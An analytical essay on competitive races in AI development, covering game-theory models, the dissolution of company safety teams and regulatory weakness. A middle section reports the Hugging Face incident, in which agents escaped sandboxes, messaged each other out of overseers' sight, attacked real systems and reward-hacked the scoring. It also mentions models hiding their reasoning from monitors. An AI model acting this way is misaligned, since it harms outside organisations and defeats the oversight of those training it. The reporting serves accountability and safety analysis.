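Han and colleagues let safe firms punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, for instance by reporting them or refusing to work with them. The punishing firm loses some of its own speed. Between the two thresholds, this reduces corner-cutting even when the punisher loses as much speed as its target. If the penalty is strong enough to halt both firms, safety prevails throughout that region. But below the first threshold, sanctions that slow the target a lot and the punisher only a little also eliminate risk-taking that would have benefited the firms.

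With rewards, a safe firm instead gives other safe firms a boost in speed, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff, and again loses some speed itself (the cost). Rewarding firms beat unsafe ones when r > 1 − (1 + boost − cost)/(3s). With a boost of 3 and a cost of 1.5, the second threshold falls from 78% to 44%. Rewarding firms make it easier for other safe firms to gain ground, but they stay rare because a safe firm that accepts help and gives none does better than the firm that helps it. Sanctions are usually more effective in the region where safety needs support, but rewards don't cause over-regulation.

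Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medicines. But if a disaster would mostly hurt the public, sanctions would suppress far fewer harmless risks, so uncertainty about the risk becomes a weaker reason to avoid them.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* proposes a way to get the benefit of sanctions without needing to know the risk. Before each race, firms can sign a mutual promise to act safely, and only signatories who break it are penalized. At intermediate risk, the most successful signatories act safely with one another and unsafely with firms that refuse to sign, so those firms can't easily beat them. At low risk, most firms don't sign and act unsafely, while at high risk they act safely without any promise. The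 results are similar whether the other signatory or an outside institution imposes the penalty. If the penalty is weak, some firms sign the promise and break it.

The scheme works because it leaves the decision about risk to the firms. This is a strength when only the firms would suffer from a mistake, but when others would suffer too, it lets firms opt out exactly when the public most needs them to sign.

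### More rivals, and more information about them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an earlier model in which each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works without a disaster. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, a disaster here leaves every firm with nothing, unlike the private loss in the model of Han and his co-authors.

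The model also includes a measure of how much each team minds losing, called enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all settle on the same safety level. The probability of disaster is then 1 − m/(en), or zero if m is at least en, where m is the maximum capability, e the enmity and n the number of teams. More teams or more enmity raise this probability. A higher m lowers it, because cutting corners on safety helps less when capability decides the race.

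With a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information usually makes the race more dangerous because it lets a team see when caution might lose it the race. If everyone knows everyone's capability, a leader well ahead of the field can be safe and still expect to win, but one with a close rival cannot. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, so adding teams can make the race safer by making a weak winner less likely. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Sharing information can also be safer than keeping it private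 if enmity and the range of capability are both low.

More recent work also finds that extra rivals tend to increase the pressure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. This is awkward for critics who dislike both the race and the concentration of AI knowledge, because merging the leading laboratories would probably ease the race but concentrate that knowledge further.

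### When rivals can respond

In the models so far, firms have little chance to see a rival slow down and respond in time. Even the conditionally safe firm doesn't help in a short race, because it loses the prize if it is cautious for one round against an unsafe rival. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), however, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what that knowledge covers, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

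Whether they race depends on the danger of doing so, which the economists summarise in one number, the effective hazard. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. There are two cut-offs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms cannot sustain a safe pace together, and racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone.
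- Between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium and a safe pace is.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half speed, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at nine-tenths of full speed, they drop to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, mostly because a firm then gains little by racing instead of pacing.

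In the middle range, both firms prefer the safe pace, but neither can bring it about alone. In one worked example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, and even that small loss is enough to make it race.

Information about rivals can make the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it makes the race safer in Fudenberg and Koh's, where a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys an AI model. The longer the delay before deployment, the bigger the lead a firm can build by cheating before its rival reacts. When the risk is moderate, a long enough delay makes a shared safe pace impossible. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. Learning that a rival is close behind can frighten a team into cutting corners, but a firm can keep its promise if it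 knows its rival has done the same. The second kind of information is probably more useful for AI companies, since they use models internally before releasing them.

The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, each firm suspects that its rival might be one that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, they could either stop immediately or race to disaster. High trust makes an endless race between two rational firms very unlikely. Better monitoring can backfire when trust is moderate, because a firm that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped has a reason to wait and stop second.

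*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is less hopeful. It describes a range of conditions in which firms race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because the fear of coming second removes the value of waiting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium. Much of the disagreement is about how bad it is to come second. In the 2026 model, if the race ends safely, the losing country still gets part of what the winner gets, though it gets less as the winner's advantage grows.

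### Can talk of a race start one?

All these models assume that there is a race. An old objection is that people who believe they are in a race will act as if they are, even if they are not. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* cites Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote about the risks of race rhetoric in 2018. Han and colleagues accept that believing in a race, "whether real or not", may lead people to cut corners, and *To regulate or not* lists the effect of rhetoric among the things its model leaves out.

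The objection is that the prize and the rival's intentions are not fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a player who races because it assumes they are hostile helps to make them hostile. Those who favour racing instead see a prisoner's dilemma, in which the other side will race regardless.

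In the basic model, whether a firm's beliefs about its rival matter depends on the risk of disaster. With s = 1.5 and a 70% risk, a firm should stay safe only if it is at least 82% confident that its rival will too. At an 80% risk, 43% is enough. A rumour could change what firms do at these levels of risk. Between a 33% and a 67% risk, cutting corners is the better choice whatever the rival does, so calmer talk about rivals would have no effect unless it changed how large or how close firms think the prize is.

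Experiments give some evidence that people react to rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on their opponent's last move and on who was ahead, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Their attitudes to risk did not fully explain this. A company that wrongly believes it is behind might do the same, though running a laboratory differs greatly from playing a game for small stakes. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put language models in a similar game and found that the models followed more extreme strategies than people did, which is a reason not to use them as stand-ins for human players.

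### Can a leader pull its rivals up?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that competition can instead make firms more careful, through a race to the top. A leading firm adopts a better safety practice, gains a reputation for it among customers and staff, and so pressures its rivals to follow. He thus rejects the assumption that a firm's only benefit from precautions is a lower risk of disaster. If customers care enough about safety, a careful firm can be slower and still earn more.

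Buyers would have to care a lot about safety to make firms careful. Suppose they distrust a careless winner so much that it collects only half the prize. With s = 1.5, the risk of disaster above which firms settle on safety falls from 78% to 56%. For safety to prevail when that risk is close to zero, a careless winner would have to lose more than three-quarters of the prize. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* contrasts AI with vaccines. A vaccine developer must show regulators evidence of safety before it can collect any of the prize, while an AI developer can usually release its product without doing so.

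Formal modelling also gives some support to the idea that a few firms can lead the rest. In *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) placed the firms of the basic model in networks where a few compete with many others and most compete with only a handful. In short races, this made unsafe development less common. Making the best-connected firms permanently safe reduced it much further, though most other firms still took chances where the risk was low. In long races, making just the best-connected of a thousand firms permanently safe was usually enough to make all the others safe, including when the firms would have earned more by taking risks.

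This depends on well-connected firms earning more simply because they compete in more places, which leads others to copy them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each firm's earnings by its number of competitors, the advantage nearly vanished. The handful of frontier laboratories also all compete with one another, which looks more like the original model, where every firm meets every other, than like a network with a few hubs.

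Amodei doesn't seem to think firms can slow the race by example alone. In January 2026 he said he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined it, but Fudenberg and Koh report that he also thought a binding deal to slow down together would be very hard to get. A firm can copy a rival's testing methods and still try to beat it to the next AI model, but copying a slower pace means giving up some of the lead. In the basic model of the race, a firm that slows down alone loses the prize.

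## What competition has done to safety and ethics work inside companies

In the models of the race, a company that skips a precaution does so knowingly and gains speed by it. Real companies also neglect safety because they don't know about a danger, someone is careless or money is short. If competition is the cause, cuts to safety work should follow rivals' advances, managers should mention rivals or launch dates when they explain the cuts, and companies under less competitive pressure should cut less.

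Each of these signs can be misleading. So much changed at AI companies in the months after ChatGPT came out that a cut in 2023 could have several causes. A manager may blame competitors for a decision that had other motives. Every company with a frontier model is in the race, so there is no obvious group to compare them with. The most convincing evidence would be a case in which staff knew of a risk, had a precaution ready and skipped it to beat a particular rival to market.

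### Teams that companies cut or moved

When Microsoft laid off around 10,000 people in January 2023, it cut its whole ethics and society team, which researched possible harms from AI and advised product teams. Some members lost their jobs and others moved to product teams. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) describes a leaked recording in which executives told the team that Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI's technology in many products as quickly as possible, and that calls to slow down for ethical reasons were unwelcome. The recording is good evidence of pressure on the team, but it doesn't prove that the pressure caused the layoffs, since technology companies were cutting more than 300,000 jobs in that period. Microsoft replied that it still had hundreds of people working on AI ethics, many of them closer to the products.

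Competition explains other cuts from the time less well. Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen engineers and ethics researchers in September 2022. Twitter cut its ethical AI team that November, less than a week after Elon Musk became chief executive. ChatGPT came out at the end of November, after both cuts, so neither company was reacting to it. Cost-cutting and a new owner explain these two cuts at least as well as competition does.

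OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety work. In 2024 it dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and it later dissolved its AGI readiness team. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that the company disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026 and gave the members other jobs. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also split up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, saying the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports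 that several senior people left at around the same time, including the head of ethics and the head of safety systems.

An organisation chart is weak evidence either way. As TNW points out, a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and specialists who sit beside the engineers may have more effect. It matters more whether somebody can still stop a release. OpenAI described the changes as streamlining. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which creates commercial pressure even when a company has no close rival.

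### Ethics suppression and ethics washing

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, by Victor Frimpong of SBS Swiss Business School, defines ethics suppression as a situation in which ethical oversight formally exists but has little practical effect on decisions. In ethics washing, by contrast, a company adopts ethical language or committees mainly to look responsible. Everyone at a company that suppresses ethics may sincerely believe in the work, but its reviewers still have little influence if they can only advise, see a product too late, or have nobody to appeal to. The remedies probably differ too, since disclosure could embarrass a company out of ethics washing, while a suppressed review team needs the power to delay a product.

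Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He chose companies that build advanced AI, publish ethical commitments, face strong competition and have had public disputes over governance. He read their policies, statements by executives and employees, journalism and academic work, and sorted the evidence under five headings:

- the ethics structures each company had
- their authority over decisions
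- the competitive pressure on the company
- the ability of staff to escalate a concern
- whether ethical influence survived in the end

Frimpong found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all had real ethics structures, but that these had less authority than their visibility suggested. Google spread responsibility across engineering, legal, policy, product and research units, which made disputes harder to resolve. Its dismissals of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell also raised doubts about how much dissent it would tolerate. OpenAI's urgency to release products left less room for caution or delay. Meta tended to respond to problems after release instead of intervening during development. Microsoft had comparatively developed rules and less visible conflict than Google or OpenAI, but Frimpong takes its case to show that even mature governance is exposed to the same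 pressure.

Frimpong acknowledges that he worked alone and from public sources, without interviews or internal records, so he can describe patterns but not what anyone intended. His choice of companies is a bigger problem for the claim about competition. He picked only companies that faced strong competition and had a public dispute, so he could not tell whether companies with less competition have fewer disputes. The Microsoft case is also weak evidence, because a company can be exposed to pressure without giving in to it. His concept is useful mainly because other researchers could test it, for example by counting how often a review has delayed or changed a product.

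### Testing time and promises that depend on rivals

Records of how long companies test each model before release would be even better evidence. If testing periods shrank whenever a rival was about to launch, competition would be the obvious explanation. Frimpong describes shorter review periods as a pattern across his four cases but gives no durations. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI laboratories publish two "clocks", the time they take to build a system and the time they take to check it. Outsiders would have to interpret these figures carefully, because automated tests can shorten the checking without making it less thorough.

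Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each laboratory to name who can stop a training run or a release, and to state whether the decision would hold if competitors carried on. A safety policy could fail the second part by letting a company weaken its safeguards once a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without them. Such a clause is defensible because one company's restraint may prevent little harm if a rival's model already poses the same danger. But if every company had one, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them. The clause would also be unusually direct evidence of how competition affects safety, because the company would have written the effect down in advance. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, which links dangerous capabilities to safeguards, to cover training as well as release. Whether the new safeguards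 hold regardless of what rivals do will matter as much as how strict they look.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped their isolated environments, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a long task by itself. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The break-in happened during tests of the models' hacking ability. Agents that should have worked separately found a way to leave one another messages, which they used to share discoveries and divide up the work.

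The dates below come from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Began exchanging messages and reaching the internet during training | One team noticed examples of both in late May |
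| Late June | Moved further into OpenAI's internal network | A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded an internal service, then set up a new message board | Security staff rebuilt the service, which wiped the first board, and the tests resumed |
| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not know about it |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own network | Learned of the breach from Hugging Face's announcement and asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
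| 19–21 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | Investigated a new alert, traced the breach to OpenAI's agents on 20 July and announced this the next day |

About eight weeks therefore passed before OpenAI understood the first signs. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what communication between the agents meant. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response."

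OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had found a general way to cheat on the test within hours. In their written reasoning, the most common motive for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so they could make cheated answers look legitimate. This is an elaborate form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. The agents gained nothing from the attack, because OpenAI's version of the scoring did not include the check they were trying to get around.

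The investigation leaves open many questions relevant to whether haste played a part. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to examine only the agents' conduct, not how well the safeguards worked or how well the company responded. Nearly all their data came from one week. METR has called for independent investigations of root causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour. Such investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

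The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities. It was more worried that present training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people will keep control of more capable agents.

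*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. The paper would put more weight on ordinary corporate liability. The two readings are largely compatible, since a model can have learned to cheat and a company can still be at fault for testing it without proper supervision.

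### How much of it was haste?

OpenAI already had automated monitors that might have stopped the attack. They read the written reasoning of models in many of its frontier training runs and in most internal coding work, but OpenAI did not run them on these tests. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The monitors it had in July might have done worse, because it has since improved them using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as running the models it covers, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to skip it.

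OpenAI explains the gap differently, saying it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and ran the hacking tests with fewer safeguards to find out what the models could do. If that is right, the company misjudged a risk, a mistake an unhurried company could also make. The failure to pass on what one team saw in May looks like ordinary poor communication.

The quick restart in July is more suggestive of competitive pressure. Security staff opened an incident on 5 July, and the tests were running again by 8 July, before anyone understood what the agents had been doing. A company with more time might have waited to find out. But OpenAI says the restart followed its repairs and does not link the timing to a deadline or a rival's launch. The panel also said the problem was "not only a question of speed." Extra months would have helped only if OpenAI had used them to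 extend its monitoring or change how it trained the agents.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the company found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another organisation's test environment and entered real organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. Anthropic's four incidents amount to about one in 35,000 records, so they were rare, but the company found them only once it had a reason to look. Similar failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta suggest a shared cause. That could be the race, or the whole industry could have underestimated how persistent its new agents were.

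### What staff say

Employees can give evidence about motives, which policies and incident reports usually leave out. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, collects some early examples. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team until 2024, said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Steven Adler, another safety researcher who left OpenAI, said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development.

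Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is more informative about the race, because he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In a post quoted by Axios, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused them of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He also said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

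Coxon and Hubinger describe partly different problems. Coxon blames the conduct of two rivals. The missing plan Hubinger describes is a gap in scientific knowledge that would exist even without a race. Competition makes the gap more dangerous by leaving less time to fill it, and Hubinger has separately said that development is becoming too fast to keep safe.

By November the worry was widespread enough that more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates talked to a reporter. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Sources described advanced models that hid their reasoning or gave a misleading version of it, which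 would weaken the kind of monitoring OpenAI now relies on. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

These are mostly anonymous fears about what executives might do, and neither company had so far released the models in question. People who resign or talk to reporters are also probably more worried than their colleagues, but those who stay have reasons to keep quiet. Ethics Unwrapped describes a senior employee at an AI start-up who thought there was a 50% chance that AI would end life as we know it. When asked why he kept building it, he said that in the meantime he got "to have a nice house and car."

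A company can also put profit first for reasons other than racing. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large needs its income to grow quickly even if no rival is close. The race probably helps explain why it made the commitments, but a truce with its competitors would not then remove the pressure to sell.

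### Delays that cost money, and practices that spread

Companies have sometimes made large sacrifices for safety. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted the work in stages under tighter controls. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold and delayed its Astra model. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. It had also found preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy.

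This counts against the view that competition makes companies ignore danger altogether. It fits better with the game theory, in which even a selfish firm becomes careful once it believes the risk to itself is high enough. OpenAI had just suffered a public failure, and by late August the Alabama attorney general's office had sent it a subpoena. It also took its strongest precautions after the damage was done. The delay to Astra was short, since OpenAI had released the model by the time Coxon resigned.

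Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security, and that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us." Both companies also have unreleased models far stronger than those they sell. Withholding them gives up revenue, but perhaps less than it seems, because a company can still use an unreleased model for its own research. Some of the danger also remains. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal use only.

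Some good practices have spread between rivals, as the idea of a race to the top would predict. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, and OpenAI's pilot with embedded evaluators followed in November. Similarly, Anthropic searched its own test records after OpenAI went public about its agents. Alarm at the incident may explain this just as well as competition for a good reputation. The copied practices also barely slow a company down. Embedded evaluators can find problems sooner, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish and cannot stop anything.

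## How a race can leave regulation too weak

Embedded evaluators can't stop a release, but a regulator could if the law gave it that power. Congress has passed no such law for frontier models. That alone doesn't prove under-regulation, because a missing rule is a failure only if the harm it would have prevented outweighs its cost. Suppose a rule costs C a year and lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from p to q, and the disaster would do harm H. The lack of such a rule is under-regulation when

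(p − q) × H > C.

A rule that costs $1 billion a year and halves a 2% chance of a $200 billion disaster passes this test, because it prevents an expected $2 billion of harm. If the chance is 0.5%, the same rule prevents an expected $0.5 billion of harm and fails. Estimates of the risk from frontier AI differ by much more than a factor of four, so careful people can disagree about whether a particular gap in the law is a mistake.

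Under-regulation can take four forms:

- **No rule.** The outgoing Republican-led Congress mostly promoted AI and declined to restrict it, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).
- **A late rule.** British ministers put off a comprehensive AI bill, partly because they feared that strict rules would scare off investors.
- **A rule without enforcement.** Republicans in Congress tried to create this situation in November 2025. As Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported, they circulated language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws.
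- **A rule weakened before it takes effect.** China's draft rules for generative AI in 2023 required every service to get a licence in advance and to produce accurate output. The final version dropped both demands but kept security assessments and strict controls on content.

The Chinese case also shows why weakening a rule isn't always a loss. No developer could have guaranteed accurate output, so the clause requiring it would probably have done little except give officials a reason to punish anyone they chose.

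### Slow law and dependent regulators

Law tends to change more slowly than technology, which legal scholars call the "pacing problem". Suppose a rule takes effect two years after its first draft. In that time, the length of task that AI models can complete would grow about a hundredfold at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or about elevenfold at the seven-month doubling time that METR found in March 2025. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, and legislators had to add provisions for general-purpose models partway through negotiations.

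Falling training costs can also make a rule obsolete. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, cites an estimate that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. A law that covered only models costing more than $1 million to train would have applied to the 2020 model but not to its 2022 equivalent.

Competition speeds up the technology, but it isn't the main reason legislatures are slow. Regulators can speed up if they have the means. Abiri points out that the median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a 1992 law and later reforms. The law let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. The drawback is that the agency now relies on those companies for part of its budget.

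AI regulators depend on companies for knowledge more than for money. An official who has only a company's account of what is dangerous and practical may come to share its view without any bribe or threat, which is a mild form of regulatory capture. The race contributes to this because when companies hide information from rivals, such as the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, they also hide it from the public. Better-funded regulators could hire more experts, but they would still need legal access to the companies' records.

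### Fear of losing to a rival state

Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that America should beat China by working to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The same year, OpenAI told the government that state AI rules could weaken national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override them. Abiri summarizes this position as "win first, tidy up later". He argues that it depends on three promises, all of which must hold.

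Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for the race to deliver its first promise, a lasting lead. Methods spread through published research, open-weight models and researchers who change jobs. On a public ranking in which users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that American export controls had hurt innovation at the firms affected.

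Test scores somewhat overstate this convergence. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap between the two countries fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year, but scores on an easy test bunch together near the top even if the models differ on harder tasks. But Raschka's more recent estimate, which put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the leading closed models, still supports the claim that a lead lasts months.

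The second promise is that removing rules speeds up innovation. Abiri answers with examples of rules that help companies. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision. It cut authorisation time by 40%, and firms in it were 50% more likely to raise capital. IBM reported that common standards for tracking the origin of data cut clearance time for outside data by 58%. A review of 58 international studies found that environmental regulation tends to encourage innovation.

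This evidence is weaker than his evidence on the durability of a lead. IBM adopted its standards voluntarily, and investors may have favoured sandbox firms because the regulator had picked promising ones. Faster drug reviews show that efficient regulation beats slow regulation, but they don't show how either compares with no regulation. One of his examples even supports the opposite conclusion. To show that China is no "wild west", he notes that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months, about twice the lag Raschka measured. But most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once officials had standardised the paperwork, so a large part of the delay came from how they ran the scheme at first.

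Abiri concedes that bad regulation can be very expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share. He argues that how a rule is designed matters more than whether there is one.

The last promise is greater national security, but Abiri thinks deregulation makes every country less safe. The dangers start with cyberattacks and disinformation, then include small groups using AI to make biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. In this account, each country removes safeguards because it fears the others' progress, and all of them face the resulting dangers. The break-in at Hugging Face supports part of this argument, because the attackers were an American company's agents and no foreign rival was involved.

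The best reply to Abiri is that even a short lead can be decisive. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, argues that early leadership in AI brings advantages that compound. If AI already about doubles the pace of Anthropic's research progress, as METR estimates, a lead of a few months could grow instead of fading. The flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI found in internet encryption also show why a short lead can matter. American officials learned of them before the public did, and would have been in a much worse position if only a hostile government had found them. Abiri partly accepts this logic. He writes that the bargain might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, but he doubts that it would.

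I think his argument refutes the general claim that safety rules make a country lose the race, but some rules still might. If a country leads by three months and a duty to report serious incidents would delay its companies by a week, that duty is hard to oppose on security grounds. A six-month assessment before each release could erase the lead and leave the country three months behind, unless its rivals faced a similar delay.

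That last condition is hard to meet, because fear of a rival also weakens international agreements. Countries including the United States and China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but its only binding commitment is to meet again. The Group of Seven rich democracies likewise made reporting on the risks of advanced models voluntary.

### Companies that can move

A government may also hold back because it expects companies to leave. Moving an activity to a place with lighter rules while still serving the same customers is called regulatory arbitrage. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe it as a game in three steps:

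1. A government decides whether to regulate what companies do on its territory.
2. Each company complies, moves the regulated activity elsewhere or leaves the market.
3. The government tolerates the evasion, enforces its rules harder or extends them to conduct abroad.

Their model has no equations, but a simple version of the company's choice can be written as an inequality. Let K be the cost of complying, M the cost of moving, and x the chance that the government then extends its law abroad and the company has to comply anyway. Moving is cheaper if M + xK < K. With K = 100 and M = 30, the company moves unless it thinks x is above 70%. A credible threat to extend the law can therefore keep companies at home even if the government never carries it out.

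Google Books is an example of successful regulatory arbitrage. Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law allows "fair use", and then showed extracts to readers in Europe. By contrast, when a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the American government emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 to extend investigators' reach to data stored abroad.

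When governments compete, companies can share their gains with a country that regulates lightly, by bringing it jobs and exports. Lancieri and colleagues count this as regulatory capture and give the example of Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other European countries bore part of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands responded with incentives of their own. Capture can also push a government to write rules that shut out foreign competitors, so it does not always weaken regulation.

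Lancieri and colleagues describe four possible results, depending on how much countries disagree and how much companies gain from selling one product everywhere:

| Result | When it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several local systems | Countries differ, but adapting products is cheap | Consumer protection |
| Harmonisation | Countries find that conflicting rules cost too much | Cooperation on competition law |
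| One jurisdiction's rules spread | Companies apply a large market's strict rule everywhere | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C after a European law |
| Fragmentation | Countries insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Control of online content |

For AI, they predict fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, mostly within blocs of friendly countries. Governments consider AI too important to let a foreign power write the rules. They also warn that companies could play governments off against one another in a race to the bottom. They cite California's governor, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 after companies invoked the innovation race. He signed a narrower bill the next year.

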